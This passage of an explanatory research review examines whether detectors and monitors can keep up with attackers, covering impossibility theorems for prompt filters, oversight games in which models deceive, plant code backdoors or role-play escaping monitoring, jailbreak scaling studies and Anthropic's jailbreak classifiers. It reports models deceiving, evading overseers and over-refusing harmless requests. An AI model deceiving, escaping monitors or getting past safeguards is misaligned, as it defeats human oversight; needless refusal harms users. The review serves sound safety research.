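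The search is also impractical for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 20 quintillion ways to replace three words in a 100-word email, and the classifier might have to run the detector on a large share of them. Because the search requires so much computation, Tramèr notes, the theorem does not extend results about computing time from classifiers to detectors. For some artificial problems, finding a robust classifier is computationally hard, but the theorem does not rule out that a robust detector for the same problem is easy to find.

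Detection and correct labeling are both the defender's tasks, so the theorem does not compare either with the attacker's task of finding the altered input. The habit of asking what a detector's reported success would imply carries over best to language models. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues suggest that tests of text defenses have often been too weak in the same way.

### Filters that run much faster than the model

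The TV bound applies to any detector, however slow, including one that would need a century to classify a single message. For example, it may be impossible for any program to distinguish a well-encrypted message from a string of random characters within a lifetime, although a program with unlimited time could try every key. TV is then close to 1, which permits nearly perfect detection, but no practical detector exists. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore also define a computational version of TV, which counts only sets of texts that a reasonably fast program can recognize.

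Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used a gap of this kind to prove a limit on prompt filters, which read each prompt and decide whether to pass it to the main model. The filter's developers can train it on data and on the model's responses, but the filter has no access to the model's internals. It must let through nearly all prompts from some source of innocent prompts, and that source must be too varied for anyone to list its prompts.

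Given any such source, the theorem states that there is a model and a method of generating adversarial prompts for which all of the following hold:

- The adversarial prompts get the model to produce harmful output.
- The model behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from innocent ones appreciably better than by guessing.

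The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation. It is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number. The puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of that large number and can use them to skip most of the work.

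*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, also lists one-way functions among its assumptions. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe both exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also establish P ≠ NP.

The argument requires that the model have enough computing time to solve the puzzle and that the filter have too little, so the filter cannot compute what the model will find. If the model can take t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is now some fixed exponent between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. It might not cover a filter that used a tenth of the model's computing time, and it does not cover one with enough time to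 solve the puzzle.

The theorem also establishes only that such a model exists. The model in the proof checks every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves any it finds and follows the instructions inside. Developers have no reason to build that on purpose, and Ball and colleagues call the behavior contrived. But they argue that an outside body such as a regulator would need filters that work on any model, including ones it can't inspect. They also point out that some weaknesses in cryptography seemed artificial but later turned out to matter. In 2016, an attacker used one such weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million.

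The reply about regulators is a good one for anyone who wants a guarantee covering all models. The Ethereum theft is weaker support, because it shows that some contrived weaknesses become real but not that this one will. A later attack inspired by the theorem is some evidence that it might. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the attack got past the filters of Google's Gemini and two other commercial chatbots. But the attack exploited what those particular filters could not read at the time, so its success doesn't show that every fast filter would miss it.

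Quanta Magazine also says that the results should hold for any filter-based system, and Ball and colleagues' revised paper concludes that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability. Both claims go further than the theorem, which establishes a limit for some models but not how much computing time an operator needs to guard the model it runs. The theorem is therefore consistent with small classifiers, such as Anthropic's, working well against jailbreaks in practice.

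The theorem on prompt filters leaves operators several options. A ticket machine that answers only 20 approved questions can compare each prompt with a list, because its innocent prompts vary too little for the theorem to apply. A linear probe on the model's activations may detect hidden instructions once the model has decoded them. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals.

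Another option is to filter the model's answers. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit on such filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In that case, however, the harm is hidden, and discovering it takes more computing time than the filter has. They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognize. For example, if a user wants instructions in plain English, the filter can read them too.

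Two further theorems in the 2025 paper cover a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key, no polynomial-time filter can tell adversarial prompts from benign ones, even if it has more computing time than the model. These results need only standard assumptions about encryption, not time-lock puzzles. But they apply only if the model was built to work against its operator or has somehow learned to.

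A theorem can guarantee that a detector will fail, but the failures may still be rare. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which studies whether a program can decide if a model's outputs follow a policy, finds infinitely many errors but notes that they may be rare. Its result sets no minimum for the average error and does not determine how likely or damaging a successful attack is. Similarly, infinitely many whole numbers are powers of ten, but only ten of the first billion are.

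Of the three limits, the filtering theorem comes closest to comparing the difficulty of attacking with that of detecting. For the model in its proof, adversarial prompts take about as long to generate as innocent ones but far longer to recognize, so producing them is much easier than recognizing them. But the attacker has this advantage because the designer built the model to solve puzzles and obey what they contain. Someone attacking an ordinary model first has to find a text that works on it, and the theorem doesn't measure how hard that is.

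## Contests between models that attack and models that detect

The filtering theorem concerns a model whose designer gave it a particular weakness. Researchers have compared attack and detection in ordinary models by having them play games in which one side tries to do something undetected and the other tries to detect it. When many models of different ability play both roles, researchers can measure how much greater ability helps each side.

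### Two ratings for each model

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran four such games with 14 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to a version of ChatGPT-4o. They call the adversary "Houdini" and the overseer "Guard". They tested overseers against adversaries in pairs and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess organizations use to rank players. Each model gets two ratings per game, one as an overseer (E_G) and one as an adversary (E_H). The overseer's chance of winning is

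p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If the adversary's rating is 200 points higher, the exponent is 200/400 = 0.5. Since 10^0.5 is about 3.16, the overseer wins 1/(1 + 3.16) of the games, or 24%. If the adversary is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins 9%. These win rates depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change them.

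If a model's overseer rating is higher than its adversary rating, it will usually catch a copy of itself. Recognition is then easier than production for that model in that game, though this may be partly because the rules favor the overseer. Whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one depends on how fast the two ratings rise with general ability.

To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used another set of Elo ratings, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. With that 274-point gap, people would prefer the strongest model's answer to the weakest's about 83% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than ability.

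They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model can't really play, and small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its skill rises in a straight line. Above g₂, it already plays as well as possible, so more general ability is no help. If g is general ability, E₁ the rating on the lower plateau and α the slope, then the model's rating E at the game is:

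- E₁ if g ≤ g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
- E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁) if g ≥ g₂

If α is 2, a model on the rising part that gains 100 points of general ability gains 200 points at the game.

The researchers first checked this shape on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, 6, 11 and 16 along the way, because no single move can add 5. The researchers had models write programs to play it. Apart from some irregularities among the weaker models, skill was flat at first, then rose with general ability, and leveled off once the models found the winning strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers kept a plateau in the curve only where the data justified one.

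### Four oversight games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to work out which of the six players is the mafioso. Each night the mafioso secretly removes a player, and each day the survivors talk and vote to remove a suspect. Engels and colleagues found that models improved in both roles as their general ability rose, but they improved faster at detection as villagers than at deception as the mafioso.

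In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and an overseer acts as judge and picks a winner. The judge can't see the text the question is about. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters didn't make judging harder. Two of the three other question sets gave similar results, and on the third, the ability of the judge or the debaters made little difference. More capable debaters argue better for both the true answer and the false one, and the two improvements can cancel out. The result is therefore less encouraging for a monitor reading a scam, which usually sees only one side's argument.

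Wargames is a role-playing game about a fictional AI company. The adversary plays an AI trying to escape, the overseer plays the company's monitoring system, and a third model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) narrates five rounds and then decides whether the AI escaped. Again, only the overseers improved with general ability. The researchers tried stricter rules to see whether stronger adversaries would do better, but little changed. They suggest this is because the models all used similar strategies. The narrator may also be part of the explanation, since it decides what happens. It brought the same invented scientist into 12% of the games, so its storytelling habits may matter as much as the players' skill. Also, a model that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out.

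In Backdoor Code, the adversary alters a working program so that it still passes its usual tests but gives a wrong answer on one input of the adversary's choosing. The overseer then reads the program and decides whether it contains something hidden. The adversary wins only if the alteration works and the overseer misses it. Here, by contrast, adversaries gained much more from general ability than overseers did, which looks bad for monitors.

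The stronger adversaries won more often because more of their code worked, not because they hid it better. Adversaries had up to five tries to produce a working backdoor, and many failed, especially the weaker models. When Engels and colleagues looked only at backdoors that worked, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer. This supports the intuition that an attacker is at a disadvantage because an attack has to work as well as escape notice. It also suggests that the disadvantage shrinks as models improve. Current models write much better code than the ones in this experiment, so most of their backdoors would presumably work, and the contest would then depend on how well adversaries hide them and overseers find them.

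The backdoors also only had to get past automated tests, and the researchers say that many would be obvious to a person. Real backdoors can be spread over several files. The rules don't penalize false alarms, so an overseer that called every program suspicious would win every game. A high rating in this game therefore does not imply a workable false positive rate. Mafia does penalize false alarms, because villagers who vote out an innocent player lose an ally.

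### When the overseer is the weaker model

If detection gains more from general ability than deception does, as in Mafia, weak overseers should do poorly. An overseer's performance then depends heavily on its capability, so one that is less capable than its adversary will do much worse than one that matches it.

Suppose each point of general ability in a game adds 1 point to a model's rating as an overseer and 0.5 points to its rating as an adversary. Suppose also that two models with a general ability of 1,200 are evenly matched.

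| Overseer's general ability | Adversary's general ability | Adversary's lead at the game | Overseer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | −200 | 76% |
| 1,200 | 1,600 | 200 | 24% |
| 800 | 1,200 | 400 | 9% |
| 1,600 | 2,000 | 0 | 50% |

The overseer's chance rises from 50% to 76% when both models improve by 400 points, but falls to 24% when only the adversary improves. The last three rows all have a gap of 400 points, yet the overseer's chance ranges from 9% to 50%, so the effect of a capability gap on detection depends on how good both models already are. In this made-up game, an operator would be better off with each generation if they could keep the gap constant, but worse off if they kept using the same monitor.

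Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, which splits a large capability gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1, overseers have a 400-point advantage over adversaries of equal general ability, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first trusted model. In a single step, the advantage and the gap cancel out, so the chance of success is 50%. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. Three steps are slightly worse, at 56%. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%. Smaller steps help only if each is easy enough to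 make up for the added chances to fail. The researchers proved that with equal slopes and no initial advantage for either side, a single step is always best.

They then used the lines fitted to their four games to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap with the best number of steps.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
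| Debate | Helps the judge only | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Helps both sides, adversaries more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Helps the overseer only | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is far higher than the others only because a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. At this gap, the judge's skill adds less than 2 points to that. In Wargames, more capable adversaries do hardly any better than less capable ones, so the low figure probably reflects a weak overseer more than a strong adversary.

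All four figures are extrapolations, because the most and least capable models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. The Mafia figure shows how this can go wrong. If the village simply removed a random player each day, starting before the first murder, it would catch the mafioso on the first day with a chance of 1/6. Otherwise four players would remain after the first night, and the second vote would succeed with a chance of 1/4. That adds up to 37.5%. A village could do worse than this if a clever mafioso talked it into the wrong votes, but it could also ignore the discussion and draw lots. The researchers assumed that the lines continue without a plateau, which may be why their estimate is so much lower. (They state that random players almost never win outside Debate, which does not seem to be true of Mafia.)

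The slopes are better supported than the success rates, but both come from 14 older models that researchers had instructed to deceive. The results may not apply to weaker models monitoring stronger ones outside games, because a real monitor may have more information than a player.

### Social deduction games

In social deduction games such as Mafia, also called Werewolf, players have secret roles. Many researchers have used these games to compare lying and lie detection in language models, and some have concluded that lying improves faster.

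One early source of that idea is *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), which tested four OpenAI models, from the small GPT-3 Ada to GPT-4, in a murder game. The players discuss each murder and vote on whom to banish. In 18 of 24 comparisons, they banished the more advanced killer less often than the less advanced one. On average, they banished the more advanced killers in 36% of games and the less advanced ones in 51%.

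However, detection improved by almost as much in the same data. Averaged over O'Gara's 16 pairings of killer and innocent models, players banished the two GPT-3 killers in about 57% of games and the two newer killers in about 30%, a drop of 27 points. When playing as innocents, GPT-3 models banished the killer in about 32% of games and the newer models in about 55%, a rise of 23 points.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) start from the hypothesis that deception scales faster than detection. They ran 100 Werewolf games, each with two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who could inspect one player's role each night, and a doctor who could protect one player. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner.

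The players were poor at spotting deception. Their suspicion scores had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.58, depending on the observer's role, which is barely better than guessing. Agarwal and colleagues report that 72% of flags were correct and that players caught 48% of deceptive statements, though the counts in their table work out to 77% and 57%. Speakers had labeled 69% of all statements deceptive, so flags placed at random would have been right about 69% of the time, close to the reported 72%.

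The labels are also a problem, because a detector that matched them perfectly would hardly be able to tell a villager from a werewolf. Villagers described 107 of their 150 statements (71%) as deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%, apparently because the villagers counted hedges and omissions as deception. The paper's summary gives quite different figures. It reports 7,320 statements, while the results section reports 324, and it puts deception at 31% of the werewolves' turns.

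The werewolves' 70% win rate doesn't show that they were good liars either. They would win about 77% of games if each day's vote removed a random player and the doctor never saved anyone, because they remove someone every night and need only equal numbers. Agarwal and colleagues compare roles rather than models of different ability, so their results can't show which skill improves faster as models become more capable. Their most useful finding for monitoring is that detection improved with more conversation. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, while suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. Weak evidence accumulated, as it does over several messages from one account.

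Another way to test detection is to have a model that took no part in the contest read the transcript. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4o play 35 ten-player games of Mafia against copies of itself, with two mafiosi in each. They then gave an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, the transcripts of these games and of 28 games between people, and asked it to name the two mafiosi.

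| | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Chance of this by guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Chance of this by guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that models deceive better than people do. The researchers tested the detector after each day of play, so the percentages come from 111 partial transcripts of the model games and 87 of the human ones. Even if each transcript had come from a separate game, the 6-point difference in the first row would be less than one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. On the fourth day, the detector did better on the model games than on the human ones, though this compares only nine transcripts with eight.

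The two sets of games differ in length as well as in who was lying. GPT-4o wrote about 110 words per message and people wrote about 6, so an average model game ran to nearly 30,000 words and an average human game to about 430. The researchers argue that length did not overwhelm the detector, because it did better when it saw more days. That is reasonable, but a long transcript could still make the mafiosi harder to find than a short one with the same clues. The comparison still shows that a detector reading someone else's conversation did better than chance but made many mistakes.

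In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave detectors much less to read. They analyzed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. Five other models each judged the same 480 single statements, half by ordinary wolves and half by ordinary villagers, after seeing two labeled examples of each. These models identified the speaker's side correctly 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is fairly impressive for one statement, often just a few sentences long, but it would be far too inaccurate for monitoring a service where attacks are rare.

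Cui and colleagues point out that they measured roles, not lies, since a wolf can tell the truth and a villager can be sincerely wrong. They left out players with special roles because those players talk about different things, and a further test suggests they were right to do so. A trained classifier separated the wolves' side from everyone else with 86% accuracy, but it separated villagers with special roles from ordinary villagers, none of whom were wolves, with 90% accuracy. Such a classifier may be learning a player's role rather than whether the player is deceiving anyone.

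The researchers also looked for verbal signs of being a wolf. The clearest was a group of words that intensify emotion, but nearly all of its effect came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too", as in "too much of a coincidence"). When they removed that word from the list, the effect vanished. An adversary who knew about this sign could easily avoid it.

### Does detection follow general ability?

The straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted describe average trends, and a particular model can be far from the line. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, found striking exceptions in a four-player version of Mafia. The mafioso kills one villager, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The remaining villager hears the two accuse each other and usually has the deciding vote. The researchers ran 14,000 games with ten models and fitted this formula for the mafioso's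 chance p of winning:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

The left side is the logit of p, the natural logarithm of the odds. On the right, m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at passing on the truth, and v is the villager's skill at detection. If v is 0, the right side is 0 and the vote is a coin toss.

The best detector was Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, which voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, voted correctly 50.6% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and ranked below two models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one game, it judged the detective's correct accusation suspiciously early and voted the detective out. A model's general ranking may therefore be a poor guide to its detection ability, so an operator choosing a small monitor should test detection directly.

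In this formula, v, which Costa and Vicente call detection, measures a tendency to side with whoever argues better. If the detective is the better speaker, with m − d = −1, doubling v from 1 to 2 reduces the mafioso's chance from 27% to 12%. If the mafioso is better, with m − d = 1, the same change raises it from 73% to 88%. This tendency catches liars only when the person defending the truth argues better, and a monitor facing a single attacker may have no one defending the truth.

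Win rates can also depend on things that have little to do with lying or catching lies. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest where 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games, including a six-player version of Mafia. In that game, some agents made so many invalid moves that the rankings partly reflected who survived their opponents' errors. Milkowski (2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us, a similar game, in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* and found that the models mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, and that equivocating rarely helped them win.

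Models also differ in how willing they are to deceive. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent in a game knows that a certain room is deadly. The share of games in which that agent deceived the others ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. A model may get a low rating as an adversary because it lies poorly or because it is reluctant to lie. If it is reluctant, the rating could understate the danger, because an attacker could try to overcome that reluctance.

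Some public leaderboards make these skills hard to tell apart. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind leaderboard for Werewolf that gives each model a single rating, although models play both sides. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* covers seven models and rates them separately as wolves and villagers. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 came first after 210 games. But each pair of models played only ten matches, and two equally good models would finish 7–3 or further apart by chance about a third of the time.

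### The capability gap and jailbreaks

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how models' ability affects jailbreaks themselves, rather than games that stand in for attacks. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The researchers had models write jailbreaks against 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attackers were open models that no longer refused harmful requests. They saw only the target's answers and used four automated methods that imitate how people write jailbreaks. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and one success per request was enough.

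They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, and defined the capability gap as the difference between the two models' logits:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The logit gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% halves a model's errors and adds 0.75 to its logit, while going from 50% to 55% adds only 0.20. For an attacker that scores 0.8 and a target that scores 0.6, the logits are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the gap is 0.98.

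For each target, the researchers fitted a line relating the gap to the logit of the attack success rate. The median line, leaving out four models that fitted badly, was

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 71% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.98 | 8% |

On this line, an attacker must be clearly more capable than its target to succeed on half the requests. Against a target that scores 0.6, it would need to score about 0.7. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so an attacker would succeed 31% of the time against an equally capable target, whether both were weak or strong. In Mafia, by contrast, Engels and colleagues found that equal progress favored the defenders.

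Panfilov and colleagues used the line to forecast that people will find it harder to jailbreak future models. They represented a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which gives a predicted success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 0.95. This forecast is the least convincing part of the study, because an exam score is a poor measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking and, as the researchers note, people reuse a weakness once they find one. It also assumes that attack methods stay about as effective as the four in the study. The stronger of those four worked across larger capability gaps between attacker and target.

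The line is also unreliable at the extremes. At a gap of −3.5, it predicts a success rate of about 0.1%, but the researchers report only that rates stayed at or below 20% for larger gaps. An operator who expects thousands of attackers would need very different precautions for a 20% success rate than for a 0.1% one.

Targets of similar ability could differ a great deal in how well they resisted attack. The four models that fit the trend badly, all early Llama models, resisted much stronger attackers than it predicts. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavier safety training, which later Llama models apparently did not receive. This helps defenders, because a developer can make a model harder to attack without making it more capable. But three of the four were Llama 2 models, which also tended to refuse harmless requests, the equivalent of a high false positive rate. A weak model trained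 specifically to write jailbreaks would also be a greater threat than its exam score suggests, although the specialized attackers tried so far often work poorly on newer targets.

Part of the study tests recognition on the attacker's side, where a judge model scores the target's answers to help pick the most promising attempt. More capable models were better judges. A better judge raised the success rate when the attacker could submit only its top-ranked attempt, but the choice of judge made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted. An attacker who can keep trying therefore has little need to be good at recognizing a good attack, whereas a monitor has to be right about each text when it arrives.

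The study contains no separate detector, so the target itself has to notice the attack and refuse. A failed attack may mean only that the target was too weak to give a useful answer. A small classifier guarding a large model would differ from it in ability and training, and could do much better or worse than the large model does alone. Small classifiers would be at a serious disadvantage against capable attackers if exam performance were what mattered, but the early Llama models suggest that training for the specific job can make up for at least part of that disadvantage.

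## Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has produced the best evidence that a small detector trained for one job can guard a much larger model. Its Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has invited hundreds of people to try to get past them.

The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that these are the most dangerous kind. A novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. One success is therefore not enough, which removes part of the attacker's usual advantage. Suppose a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting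 a detailed answer about each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a strategy that works on one question will probably work on the others.

### Training from a written list

The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, explains that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Sharma and colleagues turn the list into a classifier in four steps:

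1. A model without safety training writes questions that cover every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions and train a language model to tell the two kinds of text apart.

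A developer can therefore respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples, without first collecting real attacks. The allowed categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry might learn to flag all chemistry.

The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier read only the main model's answer and updated its estimate after every token (a word or part of a word), so it could stop an answer partway through. This was necessary because users see an answer while the model is still writing it, and they could read harmful text before a later check flagged it.

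### Early tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 of them took an active part. The researchers estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answers.

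The attackers could adapt because they knew how the system was built and, for most of the program, could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and stopping attacks is much easier when a system can refuse that many requests.

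Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and limited it to chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. It also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. The figures people usually quote for the first generation come from this version, not from the prototype that survived the human testing.

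In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of its classifiers to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. The classifiers stayed the same all week, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough. That feedback makes repeated guessing work, but a real attacker could get it only by following the instructions.

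In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, training a model as a classifier made up for a difference in size. The trained Haiku classifiers gave better protection than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that the researchers only instructed to act as a classifier, even when they gave it 32 examples. But when they trained models of five sizes in the same way, the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks.

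### Judging an answer together with its question

Further testing at Anthropic revealed a weakness in using separate input and output classifiers. Some attackers disguised the request or had the model disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that the answer made no sense without the prompt. As a harmless example, "the second one, for twenty minutes" could be about almost anything. The output classifier received only the answer, and the input classifier ran before the answer existed.

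In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt, and then the answer alongside it as the model writes. They made it without special training, by giving their standard input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, both sides of the conversation.

Anthropic compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which it defines as attacks that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers (0.0187 per thousand queries) and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.0089 per thousand). Four of the 13 were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each to find, by the testers' own estimates. Testers found one universal jailbreak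 against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

These counts are small. If the two systems had been equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The improvement could also be due to model size. The old output classifier was smaller than Haiku, so the exchange classifier was a larger model as well as having more to read, which is why it took 50% more compute to run. Context is still a convincing explanation, since no classifier of any size could reliably interpret an answer whose meaning depends on a prompt it hasn't read.

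### Two-stage screening

To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues had a lightweight classifier screen every exchange and pass the suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses a little computing time instead of annoying a user, so the operator can set that stage's threshold low. The first classifier can then be weaker than one working alone would need to be.

The system used two stages to guard Claude Opus 4, an older model that costs many times more to run than either stage. The first stage was an internal model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the second was a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5. The first stage passed about 10% of exchanges to the second. If the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange and the second costs 3, the average cost per exchange is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for using the better second stage on everything.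 The first stage accounts for 77% of the 1.3 units because it processes every exchange.

The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. But the newer Haiku model and better engineering had already reduced the second stage's compute by a factor of three, so the screening itself accounts for a factor of roughly two.

Screening also gives attackers a new opening, because an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the large one. The researchers therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests, though an adaptive attacker could still target the weaker stage. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, or 0.0088 per thousand, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. This suggests that the small first stage did not visibly reduce robustness, although finding a vulnerability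 took less time, 33 hours on average.

No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results reflect what participants managed to do for the money on offer, and a better equipped attacker may do more.

### Adding a probe

Since the first stage made up most of the cost, the next step was to replace it with something cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe on the main model's activations. Let ψ_t be the list of all the activations the model computes at token t, taken from every layer. The probe gives the exchange so far a score z_t and turns it into a probability of harm p_t:

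z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here w holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of 3 to 95% and a score of −3 to 5%.

In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

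A probe that gives a verdict at every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If an answer is 1,000 tokens long, one stray high score is enough to block it. The researchers therefore average the score over the last M tokens:

average score at t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The researchers found that averaging over about 16 tokens (M = 16) worked best. Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 10. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average score is −2.2, which corresponds to about 10%. If all 16 tokens score 3, the average is 3 and the probe flags the passage. Averaging over many more tokens made the results worse, perhaps because harmless text then outweighs a short harmful passage. In actual use, the researchers instead use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

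Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, training would penalize the probe for correctly giving the harmless opening a low score. The researchers therefore weight each token's error in proportion to e^(average score/τ), where τ is a constant they set to 1. A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average score of −3, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange hardly counts. Any confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because a single flag would stop the answer.

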